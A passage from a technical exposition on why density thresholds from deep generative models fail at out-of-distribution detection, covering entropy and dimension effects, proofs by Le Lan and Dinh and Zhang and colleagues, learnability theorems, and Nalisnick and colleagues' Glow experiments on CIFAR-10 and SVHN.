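| Divergence from the model | 0 | 0.318 |
| Entropy | 1.419 | 0.726 |
| Average log density | −1.419 | −1.044 |

The novel data lose 0.318 because they don't fit the model but gain 0.693 because they are less spread out, so they score 0.375 higher on average. In one dimension, that gave an AUROC of 0.30. In 3,072 dimensions, the average gap grows to 1,152 nats, while the standard deviation of the difference between a random novel score and a random familiar one is only about 40. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity is far from its average, to bound how often a novel input scores higher than a familiar one. Here it guarantees that this happens in more than 99.8% of pairs, so the AUROC is below 0.002.

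The model is perfect and the two datasets are easy to tell apart. Novel inputs lie about 27.7 from the centre and familiar ones about 55.4, so a rule that flagged everything within 41 of the centre would make almost no mistakes. The density threshold fails because it flags only inputs that are unusually far from the centre.

Exchanging the two datasets removes the problem. A model of the narrower distribution scores the wider data 1.5 nats per dimension below the familiar data, so a threshold catches virtually all of the wider data. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point to the same asymmetry in images, where the simpler of two datasets tends to get the higher score whichever one the model learned from. They argue that CIFAR-10 is more complex than SVHN and so presumably has higher entropy, but they didn't measure either entropy and acknowledge that entropy is difficult to estimate in high dimensions.

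### High density with almost no probability

Data that lie near a surface can have an extremely high density because they occupy so little volume. Suppose that points spread evenly along a line one unit long in a plane, within a strip of width ε. Their density is 1/ε, which grows without limit as the strip gets thinner, although the total probability remains 1. More generally, if data lie within about ε of a k-dimensional surface in d dimensions, their density is roughly proportional to

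ε^(−(d−k)).

If data lie in a thin layer around a 40-dimensional surface in 3,072 dimensions, making the layer ten times thinner adds about 6,981 nats to the log density. For a 25-dimensional surface, it adds about 7,016. The extra 35 nats multiply the density by about 10¹⁵, so data with fewer ways to vary can have a much higher density just because the layer is thin.

The local intrinsic dimension at a point is the number of independent directions in which data can vary around it. It is 1 at every point on a circle drawn in a plane, because one can move only along the circle. It can vary within a dataset, so in a set of simple and complicated images, some may lie on surfaces with few dimensions and others on surfaces with many.

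*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example to show how high density and low probability can occur together. The example is a mixture of two normal distributions, far apart in three dimensions. One is a thin disc with standard deviations (σ, σ, ε) and represents familiar data. The other is a needle with standard deviations (ε, σ, ε) and represents novel data. The needle has a small weight δ, and the disc has weight 1 − δ.

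The peak density of a three-dimensional normal distribution is its weight divided by (2π)^(3/2) times the product of its standard deviations. The ratio between the two peaks is therefore

needle peak / disc peak = δσ / [(1 − δ)ε].

When δ is tiny, the needle has the higher peak if ε < σδ. Take σ = 1, ε = 10⁻⁷ and δ = 10⁻⁶:

| | Disc | Needle |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.999999 | 0.000001 |
| Peak density | 635,000 | 6,350,000 |
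| Probability divided by peak density | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Local intrinsic dimension | 2 | 1 |

A million draws from this model would include only one from the needle on average, yet the needle's peak density is ten times the disc's because it has a millionth of the probability in about a ten-millionth of the disc's volume. The second-to-last row of the table gives a rough measure of each component's volume. A density threshold with a 5% false alarm rate would flag only about 0.6% of inputs from the needle.

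The effect favours simple novel data. If the familiar data formed the needle and the novel data formed the disc, the disc would need ten million times the needle's probability to reach the same peak density. The model would then generate almost nothing but novel data. Kamkari and colleagues point out that trained models don't do this.

Local intrinsic dimension also determines how quickly the probability inside a small ball around a point grows with the ball's radius. If the ball is wider than the layer is thick, doubling its radius increases that probability about fourfold on the disc but only twofold on the needle. Kamkari and colleagues argue that something similar holds for trained models, and they combine density with an estimate of this dimension to detect novel inputs.

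Maximum likelihood does little to prevent such a needle. Adding one with δ = 10⁻⁶ to an otherwise perfect model lowers the log density of each training input by only a millionth of a nat, or 0.05 nats in total over 50,000 inputs. It also changes the total error, in the sense that Vandermeulen and colleagues use, by at most two parts in a million. A model can therefore be nearly perfect by any average measure and still have a needle of density where there should be none. This does not explain why the needle should appear exactly where novel images lie, which Kamkari and colleagues suggest depends on which image features the networks pick up.

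### Perfect models and fitted ones

The curse of dimensionality is purely an estimation problem and would vanish if we knew the true density. Concentration and the entropy effect would remain, since both calculations with normal distributions used the exact density. A better network or more data can't change which of two inputs has the higher true density.

The needle may be an error of the model, as in the version that Kamkari and colleagues have in mind, where the true density there is close to zero. But the mixture could also be the true distribution, in which case one familiar input in a million comes from the needle. Suppose that 1% of all inputs are novel and that they all come from the needle too. It would then contain about 10,000 novel inputs for every familiar one, and a perfect density model would still rank most of the novel inputs as more familiar than the data in the disc.

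How far the entropy argument applies to images depends on whether the distributions of familiar and novel images overlap. A normal density is positive everywhere, but the distribution behind CIFAR-10 might give no probability to pictures of house numbers. A perfect model would then give house numbers an average log density of minus infinity, their divergence from the model would be infinite, and any threshold would flag them. Real models give such images finite and often high densities, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the problem.

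They add that images may have no density in pixel space, because data that lie exactly on a thin surface would have infinite density on it and zero density everywhere else. Adding noise to the pixels, as Nalisnick and colleagues did during training, thickens the surface and makes the density finite. But the scores then depend partly on the amount of noise, which affects images on surfaces of different dimensions by different amounts.

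## Proofs that a correct density is not enough

Thresholding the density of the familiar data can miss novel inputs even when that density is known exactly. Two papers proved versions of this in 2021 but explained it differently. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, attribute the failure to the choice of representation, because rewriting the same data in another form can change which inputs have a low density. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that every detector is useless against some novel source, but they think a correct density would suffice for the pairs of image sets commonly used in tests. Later theorems address whether any method can learn to detect novelty from familiar examples alone.

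### The same data in different coordinates

A hospital monitor can record a patient's heart rate r in beats per minute, or the interval t between beats in seconds. Since t = 60/r, the two records contain the same information. Suppose that among healthy patients the density of the heart rate is 0.002 at 40 beats per minute and 0.001 at 120. A threshold of 0.0015 then flags the rate of 120 and passes the rate of 40. Converting to intervals multiplies each density by r²/60, which gives about 0.053 for the slower rate and 0.24 for the faster one, so a threshold of 0.1 flags the slower rate instead.

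This follows from the change-of-variables formula that normalizing flows use. If z = f(x) and f is invertible, then

density of z = p(x) / |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is again the Jacobian of f. A change of units preserves the ranking, but 60/r stretches some parts of the scale more than others.

Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, no continuous, invertible change of representation should change a detector's verdict. They argue by analogy with classification. An encrypted photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat, and anyone with a perfect classifier for the original can decrypt the photograph and then classify it. Likewise, whether something is an anomaly should depend on the thing itself, not on how it is represented. Three constructions show how badly density thresholds violate this principle.

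The simplest proof transforms the data so that density no longer ranks one point above another. For a single number x, let F(x) be the share of familiar values below x. Replacing x with F(x) spreads the familiar data evenly between 0 and 1, so the new density is 1 throughout that range. If the familiar data are standard normal, 0 moves to 0.5 and 2.5 moves to 0.994. A 5% density threshold flags 2.5 before the change, but afterwards both points have the same density, so no density threshold can separate them. In many dimensions, one transforms the first coordinate in this way, then the second using its distribution given the first, and so on. This transformation, known as a Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement, spreads the familiar data evenly over a cube. It requires only that the familiar density be positive throughout a convex region, meaning a region that contains the straight line between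 any two of its points.

### Imposing any ranking

Le Lan and Dinh's Proposition 1 goes further, because one can choose the new ranking. Let s(x) be any continuous score that stays above some positive number. There is then an invertible map after which the density at each point equals s(x), and the map changes only one coordinate. It leaves x₁, …, x_(D−1) alone and replaces the last coordinate with

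z_D = ∫₀^(x_D) p(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t) / s(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t) dt.

The integrand is positive, so z_D always increases with x_D and the map is invertible. Since the other coordinates stay the same, the determinant of J(x) is the derivative of z_D with respect to x_D, which is p(x)/s(x). Dividing p(x) by this determinant gives s(x), which completes the proof.

For example, suppose 95% of familiar values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 5% evenly between 1 and 2. The densities are 0.95 and 0.05. To reverse the ranking, choose a score of 0.5 for the first interval and 1 for the second. The map then stretches the first interval to a length of 1.9 and shrinks the second to 0.05. The intervals still have probabilities of 95% and 5%, but the common values now have the lower density. Strictly, the score has to change smoothly between the intervals, but this makes little difference. Le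 Lan and Dinh use the same method to make a threshold flag any ball of familiar inputs, as long as fewer than half of familiar inputs fall in it.

This can happen even when the final distribution is fixed in advance, as it is when a normalizing flow maps images to a standard normal. Proposition 2 shows that in two or more dimensions, for any two points inside the region, there is a map that swaps their densities but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. In a two-dimensional standard normal, for example, the density at the centre is about 3,000 times the density four units away, yet a map can swap these two points while the data as a whole remain standard normal.

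The proof first spreads the data evenly over a cube, then stretches the cube until some ball inside it contains both points at equal distances from the ball's centre. Next, it twists the ball. Points at that distance turn by half a circle, which swaps the two. Points further out turn less, and those on the ball's surface don't move. Twisting preserves volume, so the data remain evenly spread, and undoing the first two steps restores the original distribution. The proof needs at least two dimensions because two points on a line have no room to pass each other.

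Proposition 2 concerns the density in the new coordinates, so it applies most directly to detectors that threshold a flow's latent density. A flow that adds the volume term gives the density in the original pixel space and avoids this swap. But the choice to measure density in pixel space still needs justification, and Proposition 1 shows how much depends on that choice.

### White pixels and dark grey ones

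Le Lan and Dinh also give an example in ordinary pixel space. They generate 15,625 pixels from three groups, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Nearly all are shades of black, with values spread evenly from 0 to 10. A few are white, with values from 255 to 256, and even fewer are dark grey, with values from 10 to 11.

The grey group has a weight of 1/10,000. Of the remaining weight, white has 1/1001 and black has 1000/1001. Black fills a cube with sides of length 10, so its volume is 1,000 times that of either other group. Each group's density is its weight divided by its volume.

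| Group | Share of pixels | Volume | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shades of black | 99.89% | 1,000 | 0.000999 |
| White | 0.0999% | 1 | 0.000999 |
| Dark grey | 0.01% | 1 | 0.0001 |

White and black have the same density, because white has a thousandth of black's probability and a thousandth of its volume. A threshold of 0.0005 passes both and flags only the dark grey. Someone looking at the picture would see about 16 white dots on a black background and would probably not notice the one or two grey pixels. A test that flags inputs whose log density is far from average gives the same result, since the log density of the white pixels is almost exactly average.

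If novelty means coming from another source, this is not an error, because all three groups belong to the familiar distribution and the white pixels are a rare but regular part of it. The example shows only that density doesn't track what people see as odd. People notice that one colour group is small, but density also depends on how widely each group's colour values are spread. A colour scale that stretched the bright end would lower white's density and make the threshold match people's judgement.

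### Every score has a blind spot

Zhang and colleagues keep the representation fixed and vary the novel source. A detector must judge each input separately, so it gives each one a score and flags some range of scores. Their first proposition is that for any such score, there is a novel source, different from the familiar one, against which the detector does no better than guessing. This holds even if the score uses the true density of the familiar data.

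Suppose familiar rolls come from a fair die and novel ones from a loaded die that always lands on six. Under the fair die, every roll has probability 1/6, so a probability threshold must flag either every roll or none. Flagging only sixes would catch every novel roll, with a false alarm rate of one in six. But that rule would be no better than guessing if the loaded die instead landed on six a sixth of the time and on one the rest of the time.

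The general proof works the same way. Many inputs must share the same score, because a continuous function reduces 3,072 pixel values to a single number. The proof constructs a new source by moving some of the familiar source's probability between inputs that have the same score. The new source differs from the familiar one, but its scores have exactly the same distribution. The detector therefore flags the same share of novel inputs as of familiar ones, whatever range of scores it flags, and the AUROC is 0.5.

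Zhang and colleagues give two such sources for the log density of a two-dimensional standard normal, which depends only on distance from the centre. The first source draws a familiar point and, if its coordinates have opposite signs, flips the sign of the second, which leaves half the plane empty. The second moves each familiar point onto the line where the two coordinates are equal, keeping its distance from the centre. A plot of a few hundred points would show the difference in both cases, but the scores have the same distribution as those of familiar points.

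The proposition rules out a universal detector. It doesn't show how well a given detector will do on the novel inputs it is likely to receive, because the proof uses a novel source chosen to exploit that detector's weakness. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers need to state which novel sources they are considering before comparing scores. Bishop's rule does this by assuming that novel inputs are uniformly distributed.

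### What follows when the sources overlap

Zhang and colleagues' second proposition is that no detector can perfectly separate familiar inputs from novel ones if the two can look the same. Suppose familiar inputs are standard normal, novel ones come from a normal distribution of the same width centred on 3, and the two are equally common. The best rule flags everything above 1.5 and still gets 6.7% of inputs wrong. The proposition does not rule out very good detection, however. If the novel inputs are centred on 10, the two distributions still overlap everywhere, but the best rule gets only about one input in 3.5 million wrong.

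The overlap must also be a region to which both sources give positive probability. In the diagonal example, every novel point lies somewhere a familiar point could fall. But a familiar point has zero probability of landing exactly on the diagonal, so a rule that flagged only the points on that line would catch every novel point with a false-alarm rate of zero.

When the familiar and novel sources overlap, a wrong model of the familiar data can also detect novel inputs better than the true density. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible score is p(x)/q(x), the ratio of the familiar density to the novel one. If this ratio has a finite integral, dividing by that integral gives a density, and thresholding that density is optimal even though it misdescribes the familiar data.

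For instance, suppose familiar inputs are standard normal and novel ones are normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The rescaled ratio of the familiar density to the novel one is a normal density with mean −1 and standard deviation 1.15. At a 5% false alarm rate, thresholding this wrong density catches 75.1% of novel inputs, while thresholding the true density catches 70.5%. The wrong density does better because its centre is further from the novel inputs.

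To get a source whose density they knew exactly, Zhang and colleagues took a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and treated the images it generated as the familiar data. They then trained a smaller Glow model on 40,000 of these images and deliberately stopped early. On fresh images from the same source, the smaller model averaged 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45 for the true density, which is about 680 bits per image worse. Yet it was slightly better than the true density at detecting celebrity faces from CelebA, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96, because its errors lowered the density of the faces more than the density of the familiar images. This is a single pair of models and a small gap, but it shows that better density estimates don't always mean better detection.

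### The dispute over CIFAR-10 and house numbers

None of this can happen if the two sources are disjoint, meaning that no input could have come from both. The true density is then zero at every novel input, so a threshold works perfectly. Zhang and colleagues think the standard pairs of image sets are disjoint. They would not expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution even with infinitely many samples. If so, a model that gives house numbers a high density is wrong, and the failures come from estimation error. They support this with an argument much like the needle example.

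They also reply to Le Lan and Dinh. A change of coordinates multiplies or divides a density, so it cannot make a zero density positive. An input outside the support, the region where familiar data can occur, therefore stays outside it in every representation. Proposition 1 does not cover this case because it requires the familiar density to be positive everywhere.

Le Lan and Dinh give several reasons for that assumption. In practice, deep generative models spread some probability over the whole input space. Adding even slight Gaussian noise to either image set makes its density positive everywhere, so the two sources then overlap. They also cite the Gaussian shell as a reason to distrust the intuition that house numbers and CIFAR-10 pictures are completely separate. Nobody knows whether anomalies lie outside the familiar support, and many definitions of an anomaly give it a small probability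 under the familiar distribution.

The point about noise is correct but weaker than it looks. Suppose that someone adds noise with a standard deviation of one brightness level to CIFAR-10, and that the nearest possible CIFAR-10 picture to some house number differs from it by ten levels in each of the 3,072 values. The density at the house number is then positive, but its logarithm is less than −150,000 nats. Ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures averaged about −7,400 nats under the Glow model of Nalisnick and colleagues, and noise of this size would lower that by a few thousand at most, so a threshold would easily flag the house number. A change of representation could still reverse the ranking, but it would have to shrink the space around the house number, relative to the space around the photographs, by a factor of more than 10²⁰ per dimension, which no ordinary image format comes close to doing.

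This calculation assumes that the distributions of the two kinds of picture do not overlap, which is the point in dispute. Zhang and colleagues call that assumption reasonable but "untestable". They also argue that overlap would have implausible consequences, such as wrong models outperforming right ones. But overlapping normal distributions have all of these consequences too, so the consequences alone are not evidence against overlap.

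Their diagnosis is also hard to extend beyond such image sets. Many seriously ill patients have a normal heart rate, so healthy and sick readings overlap, and a threshold flags different patients depending on whether the density is over heart rates or the intervals between beats. But when the sources are disjoint, the detector doesn't need the density's exact values because, as Zhang and colleagues observe, only the boundary of the familiar support matters.

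### Ratios and deliberate representations

The ratio of two densities does not depend on the choice of coordinates. If q(x) is the density of novel inputs, changing coordinates divides both p(x) and q(x) by the same |det J(x)|, which cancels in p(x)/q(x). Le Lan and Dinh recommend density ratios for this reason, and several practical scores for images take this form.

Thresholding the density of z means thresholding p(x)/|det J(x)|, which is a ratio test with a reference density proportional to |det J(x)|. Choosing coordinates therefore means choosing a reference density, and by Proposition 1 it can be almost any density.

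In the heart-rate example, suppose that all readings lie between 30 and 200 beats per minute, which correspond to intervals of 2 and 0.3 seconds. The ratio q/p, where a higher value is more suspicious, depends on which scale the novel readings cover evenly:

| Novel readings spread evenly over | Ratio at 40 beats per minute | Ratio at 120 beats per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rates | 2.9 | 5.9 |
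| Intervals | 11.0 | 2.5 |

Each row is the same whether it is calculated from rates or from intervals. The rows differ because they make different assumptions about where sick patients' readings fall, which a doctor could investigate. With a plain density threshold, the choice of scale makes that assumption implicitly. A ratio still requires someone to supply q(x), and a bad guess about novel inputs produces a bad detector in every coordinate system.

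Another response is to reject the principle of invariance. Classifiers learn from labels, which determine the right answer however the inputs are represented, so with enough data the representation should stop mattering. A novelty detector trained only on familiar inputs has no labels. Its representation may be the only information it has about which differences count as large, and more data can't replace that information. An engineer who measures vibration on a logarithmic scale because faults multiply its strength is putting knowledge into the detector, and there is no reason the detector should flag the same inputs without it.

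Le Lan and Dinh accept that a representation can carry prior knowledge, but object that researchers rarely justify the one they use. Their concern is that images are processed for other purposes, not that people design formats to mislead detectors. Manufacturers tuned film and sensors to reproduce the "Shirley card", a reference portrait for colour calibration, and the makers of CIFAR-10 and SVHN shrank their pictures to a convenient size. Learned features don't automatically solve the problem. Even if a representation keeps only a few meaningful features, rescaling each one separately can make the densities misleading.

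Invertible maps leave the probabilities of text and other discrete data unchanged, so the argument doesn't apply to them directly. Le Lan and Dinh point out that a similar choice remains about which inputs count as the same. Splitting one category into ten near-identical ones divides its probability among them and can push each below the threshold.

### What familiar examples alone can teach

Even if familiar and novel inputs don't overlap, a detector has to find the boundary between them from a finite training set. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask when this is possible in principle. They consider a collection of pairs, each with a familiar source and a novel one, and a learner that sees examples only from the familiar source. They call detection learnable if some method approaches the best available rule as the training set grows, at a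 rate that holds for every pair.

If the collection includes every possible pair, detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where there is no real choice of rule. Overlap is enough to cause this. In the example with normal distributions centred on 0 and 3, accepting everything is nearly perfect when novel inputs are very rare, and flagging everything is nearly perfect when almost all inputs are novel. To match the best rule at both extremes, a single rule would need to have no false alarms and no misses. That is impossible, because even the best rule gets 6.7% wrong when familiar and novel inputs are equally common. The right rule therefore depends on how common novel inputs are, and the training data contain no information about that. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, add that this obstacle can disappear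 if the learner knows the share of novel inputs in advance.

Disjoint sources don't guarantee success either, as Fang and colleagues show, under mild conditions, for families of rules with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules in a family can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension is enough to guarantee learning. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), a longer treatment, reaches the same two negative conclusions.

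Fang and colleagues prove that, for detectors built from fully connected neural networks, disjoint sources are learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, since CIFAR-10's format, for example, allows about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible pictures. But the condition is of little practical help. When it holds, a learner could accept only the inputs it had already seen, and this works once the training set is much larger than the number of possible inputs.

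Garov and Chaudhuri relax the definition by letting the amount of data needed depend on the pair of sources. They call this non-uniform learnability, whereas uniform learnability requires one sample size to work for every pair. Disjointness still isn't enough, even with no limit on the rules the learner may use. Suppose familiar inputs cover the interval from 0 to 1 evenly except for one tiny gap, and novel inputs all fall in the gap. Any finite training set leaves spaces between its points, and the real gap may be smaller than any of them. If the learner accepts inputs in these spaces, it misses the novel inputs, and if it flags them, it rejects nearly every new familiar input. More data would eventually reveal the gap, but the amount needed depends on the gap's width, which is unknown, so the learner can't tell when to stop collecting.

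This result also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a perfect rule exists within a family of finite VC dimension. The counterexample uses rules that each accept everything between 0 and 1 except a single point. This family has a VC dimension of 1.

A separate "no free lunch" theorem indicates how large the error can be. It concerns 3N inputs, of which any 2N might be familiar and the other N novel. After N training examples, the learner has seen at most N of the familiar inputs, which leaves at least N familiar and N novel ones that it cannot tell apart. If it flags every unseen input, it wrongly rejects at least half of the familiar ones, and if it accepts every unseen input, it misses all the novel ones. When half of the test inputs are novel, its average error over the possible arrangements is therefore at least 25%, however large N is.

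Extra assumptions make detection possible. Garov and Chaudhuri work through several, and in each case below the two sources are disjoint:

| Further assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| The sources are more than a known distance apart | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| Either density is smooth, to a known degree | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum width |
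| The familiar region is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| The familiar region is convex and its data have a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

When the sources are more than a distance τ apart, the learner can draw a ball of radius τ around every training input and accept anything inside one of the balls. No ball contains a novel input, and the balls gradually cover the familiar data. If the familiar region is convex, everything between the training inputs must be familiar, so the learner can accept the smallest convex shape that contains them. This fails if most of the data lie exactly on a circle, because a polygon with finitely many corners on the circle touches the circle only at those corners. Requiring the data to have a density rules out this case.

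The smoothness assumption comes closest to justifying a density threshold. It is known as Hölder continuity and limits how quickly the density can change:

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ C · |x − y|^γ,

where C and γ are known constants. Since the familiar density is zero at any novel input, it can only be small nearby. With C = 0.5 and γ = 1, a point where the density is 0.1 must be at least 0.2 away from every novel input. A learner can therefore estimate the density and accept the regions where it is high enough, and Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this works. If the novel density is the smooth one, they use small balls around the training inputs instead.

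These guarantees depend on constants that the learner must know beforehand, and familiar examples alone can't show whether the sources are disjoint or how far apart they are. The guarantees can also require an enormous amount of data, because the number of small balls needed to cover a region grows exponentially with dimension.

Fang and colleagues take the theorems to mean that no single algorithm will work everywhere, and that detection is more promising when novel images differ greatly from familiar ones in both content and style. They leave the question open for novel inputs that closely resemble familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri note that detectors often perform reasonably well on benchmarks despite the negative results. One explanation they suggest is that the theorems let an adversary choose the worst pair of sources for each method, whereas nobody chooses benchmark datasets that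 way. They propose studying average cases instead.

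## Deep generative models that rate unfamiliar images above familiar ones

A density threshold can fail to flag novel images even when nobody chose them to exploit a weakness. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues trained deep generative models on one image dataset and found that, for several common pairs of datasets, the models gave higher densities to images from the second dataset than to images from the first. They had expected lower densities. Other researchers have since found the same pattern in newer models, including diffusion models, although some pairs produce it with one model and not with another.

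### The experiment with Glow

Most of the experiments used Glow, a normalizing flow that computes its density exactly, so a loose bound can't explain the results. Nalisnick and colleagues trained one copy on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST, using a version small enough for a single graphics processor. This version performed almost as well as the original Glow, averaging 3.46 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 images against the original's 3.35. Each copy then scored new images from its own dataset, images from a different dataset of the same format, and two kinds of artificial image. The table gives the average scores in bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher density.

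| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| New images from the training dataset | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Images from another dataset | 2.389 (SVHN) | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| Images with one constant value | 0.589 (mid-grey) | 0.339 (black) |
| Random images | 15.773 | 8.686 |

A model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gives SVHN house numbers a log-density 1.075 bits per dimension higher than it gives photographs like those it was trained on. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the gap is about 3,300 bits, so a house number typically gets about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a photograph. For MNIST digits and a model trained on FashionMNIST clothing, the gap is 1.125 bits per dimension, or about 880 bits over 784 values. Histograms show that the unfamiliar dataset's scores are shifted upwards as a whole, so a few extreme images don't explain the gap.

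Constant images get the highest densities, which earlier researchers had also noticed in generative models. Random images get by far the lowest, so a threshold would catch them easily. This agrees with Bishop's argument, which assumes that novel inputs are spread evenly, as random noise nearly is. Thresholding has trouble with novel images that are plainer than the familiar ones.

The CIFAR-10 model scores house numbers above photographs, but it fits house numbers worse than a Glow trained on SVHN does. The SVHN model averages 2.057 bits per dimension on new house numbers, which is better by 0.332, or about 1,020 bits per image. As in Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's entropy argument, the average negative log density is the entropy of the images plus their divergence from the model. House numbers therefore have an entropy of at most 2.057 bits per dimension, and their divergence from the CIFAR-10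 model is at least 0.332. The same reasoning can't prove that the photographs have higher entropy, because 3.464 is only an upper limit on theirs.

### Other models and other datasets

Nalisnick and colleagues repeated both comparisons with a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder. In all four cases, the novel images again tended to receive higher densities than the familiar ones. RealNVP, an earlier flow model, behaved like Glow.

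PixelCNN assigned a probability to each possible brightness level, so its score is a true probability, which an invertible recoding of the images would not change. Le Lan and Dinh's argument about the choice of coordinates shows that density thresholds can fail, but given the PixelCNN result, it can't fully explain why they fail on images.

Glow models trained on CelebA's faces or on ImageNet also gave higher densities to SVHN's house numbers than to familiar images. The ImageNet model gave modestly higher densities to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, than to ImageNet. The effect is not symmetric. A Glow trained on SVHN gave lower densities to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN, and one trained on MNIST gave lower densities to FashionMNIST than to MNIST, as desired.

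Neither early stopping nor averaging several models solved the problem. SVHN images received higher densities than CIFAR-10 images throughout training, so stopping sooner would not have helped. Nalisnick and colleagues also trained five copies of Glow from different random starting points, because such networks might disagree about unfamiliar inputs, as classifiers often do. Averaging their densities barely changed the gap.

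Such averaging can do little when the copies agree. The mean of five densities is at least a fifth of the largest, so the ensemble's log density can be at most about 2.3 bits below the highest of the five. To lower the log density of house numbers by 3,300 bits, all five models would have to assign them a low density. An ensemble can still be useful with a different test, one that scores how much the models disagree.

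### The two terms of the flow density

A flow's log density is the sum of a latent density term and a volume term, which Nalisnick and colleagues plotted separately for the CIFAR-10 model. The latent term was slightly lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 photographs, as it should be. The volume term was much higher for house numbers, which outweighed the difference in the latent term.

The volume term was suspect for another reason. Maximum likelihood training favours large values of this term, which make the flow's output sensitive to small changes in the image. Designers of other neural networks have long penalised such sensitivity, on the grounds that small changes are usually noise.

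To test the suspicion, Nalisnick and colleagues built a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. Its layers shift values without scaling them, so they contribute nothing to the volume term. Glow also mixes the colour channels at each pixel by multiplying them by a learned matrix U. On an image with height h and width w, this contributes

h · w · log |det U|,

which depends on the model's weights but not on the image. If varying volume were the cause, this constant-volume flow should have ranked the two datasets correctly. But it still gave SVHN higher densities than CIFAR-10.

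Since the volume term is now constant, the whole difference must come from the latent density, which ranked the two datasets correctly in the ordinary Glow. Which term causes the error therefore depends on how the flow is built. The published code for Glow caps the volume term by limiting each scale factor to less than 1, but Nalisnick and colleagues report that this doesn't fix the problem either.

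### A prediction from pixel variance

The constant-volume flow is simple enough to analyse. Let x₀ be the average image, g the slope of the model's log density at x₀, and C the matrix of its second derivatives there. A second-order expansion gives

log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + g · (x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ C (x − x₀).

Nalisnick and colleagues average this over each dataset and subtract. The first term is the same for both and cancels. If both datasets have x₀ as their mean, the second term averages to zero. What remains is

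average over SVHN − average over CIFAR-10 ≈ ½ Tr[C (Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR)],

where each Σ is a covariance matrix of pixel values and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Around a peak in the density, the curvature is negative, so the dataset with less variance gets the higher average score. The standard normal distribution is the simplest case. Its log density is a constant minus x²/2, so data centred on 0 score a constant minus half their variance.

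For the constant-volume flow, the curvature in each direction comes out as −α²/σ². Here σ² is the variance of the latent distribution, and α depends on the colour channel and on the weights that mix the channels. The only other quantities needed are the variances of the pixels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the variances of CIFAR-10's pixels add up to 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 in the three colour channels. For SVHN, the sums are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6. Substituting the differences gives

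average over SVHN − average over CIFAR-10 ≈ (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / (2σ²).

Squares are never negative, so the formula predicts that SVHN's house numbers will score at least as high as CIFAR-10 whatever the weights are. This would explain why training for longer and averaging five models made so little difference. Nalisnick and colleagues add that using another latent distribution with a single smooth peak, such as the logistic, would not change the sign of the predicted difference. They conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean but less variance.

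Several of the formula's other predictions also held. Swapping the datasets reverses the predicted sign, which matches the observed asymmetry. Of the colour datasets, ImageNet has the highest variance and SVHN the lowest, so a model trained on ImageNet should assign the highest densities to SVHN, followed by the two CIFAR datasets, and it did. Reducing contrast also reduces variance, and when Nalisnick and colleagues moved pixel values towards mid-grey, the densities of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images rose.

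### How far the variance explanation goes

Nalisnick and colleagues call the expansion a crude approximation. It is accurate only near the average image, a grey blur far from actual photographs. It also assumes that the two datasets have equal means. They support this by showing that SVHN's average pixel values lie within the range of CIFAR-10's and that no pixel's averages differ by more than 38 of the 256 brightness levels. But if the three channels have equal weight, a typical difference of about 27 levels would lower the likelihood of SVHN's house numbers as much as their smaller variance raises it.

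The derivation also assumes that the covariance matrices are diagonal, meaning that pixels vary independently. This is untrue of photographs, where neighbouring pixels are usually similar. Under this assumption, the formula is exactly what a normal distribution with independent pixels would give. It would predict the same gap if someone scrambled the pixels of every SVHN image in the same way, because each channel's variances would still add up to the same total. But a scrambled house number looks like noise, and the scores for random images suggest that Glow scores noise very differently from pictures.

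A sharper check of the variance formula comes from Kim and Yoon (2026), *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and added random noise to the SVHN images only. The AUROC was close to 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01, or between two and three brightness levels. Under the variance formula, the noise would have to make up the whole difference in variance just for the scores to be equal, which would take a standard deviation of at least 0.08, or about 20 brightness levels, regardless of the channel weights.

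The noise reversed the ranking while adding less than a fiftieth of the variance the formula requires. Their Glow model both scales and shifts values, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to it. Still, the result suggests that the density depends heavily on something that faint noise destroys, such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels. The contrast experiment can't separate the two explanations, because moving every pixel towards grey both reduces the variance and makes neighbouring pixels more alike.

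### Independent reports

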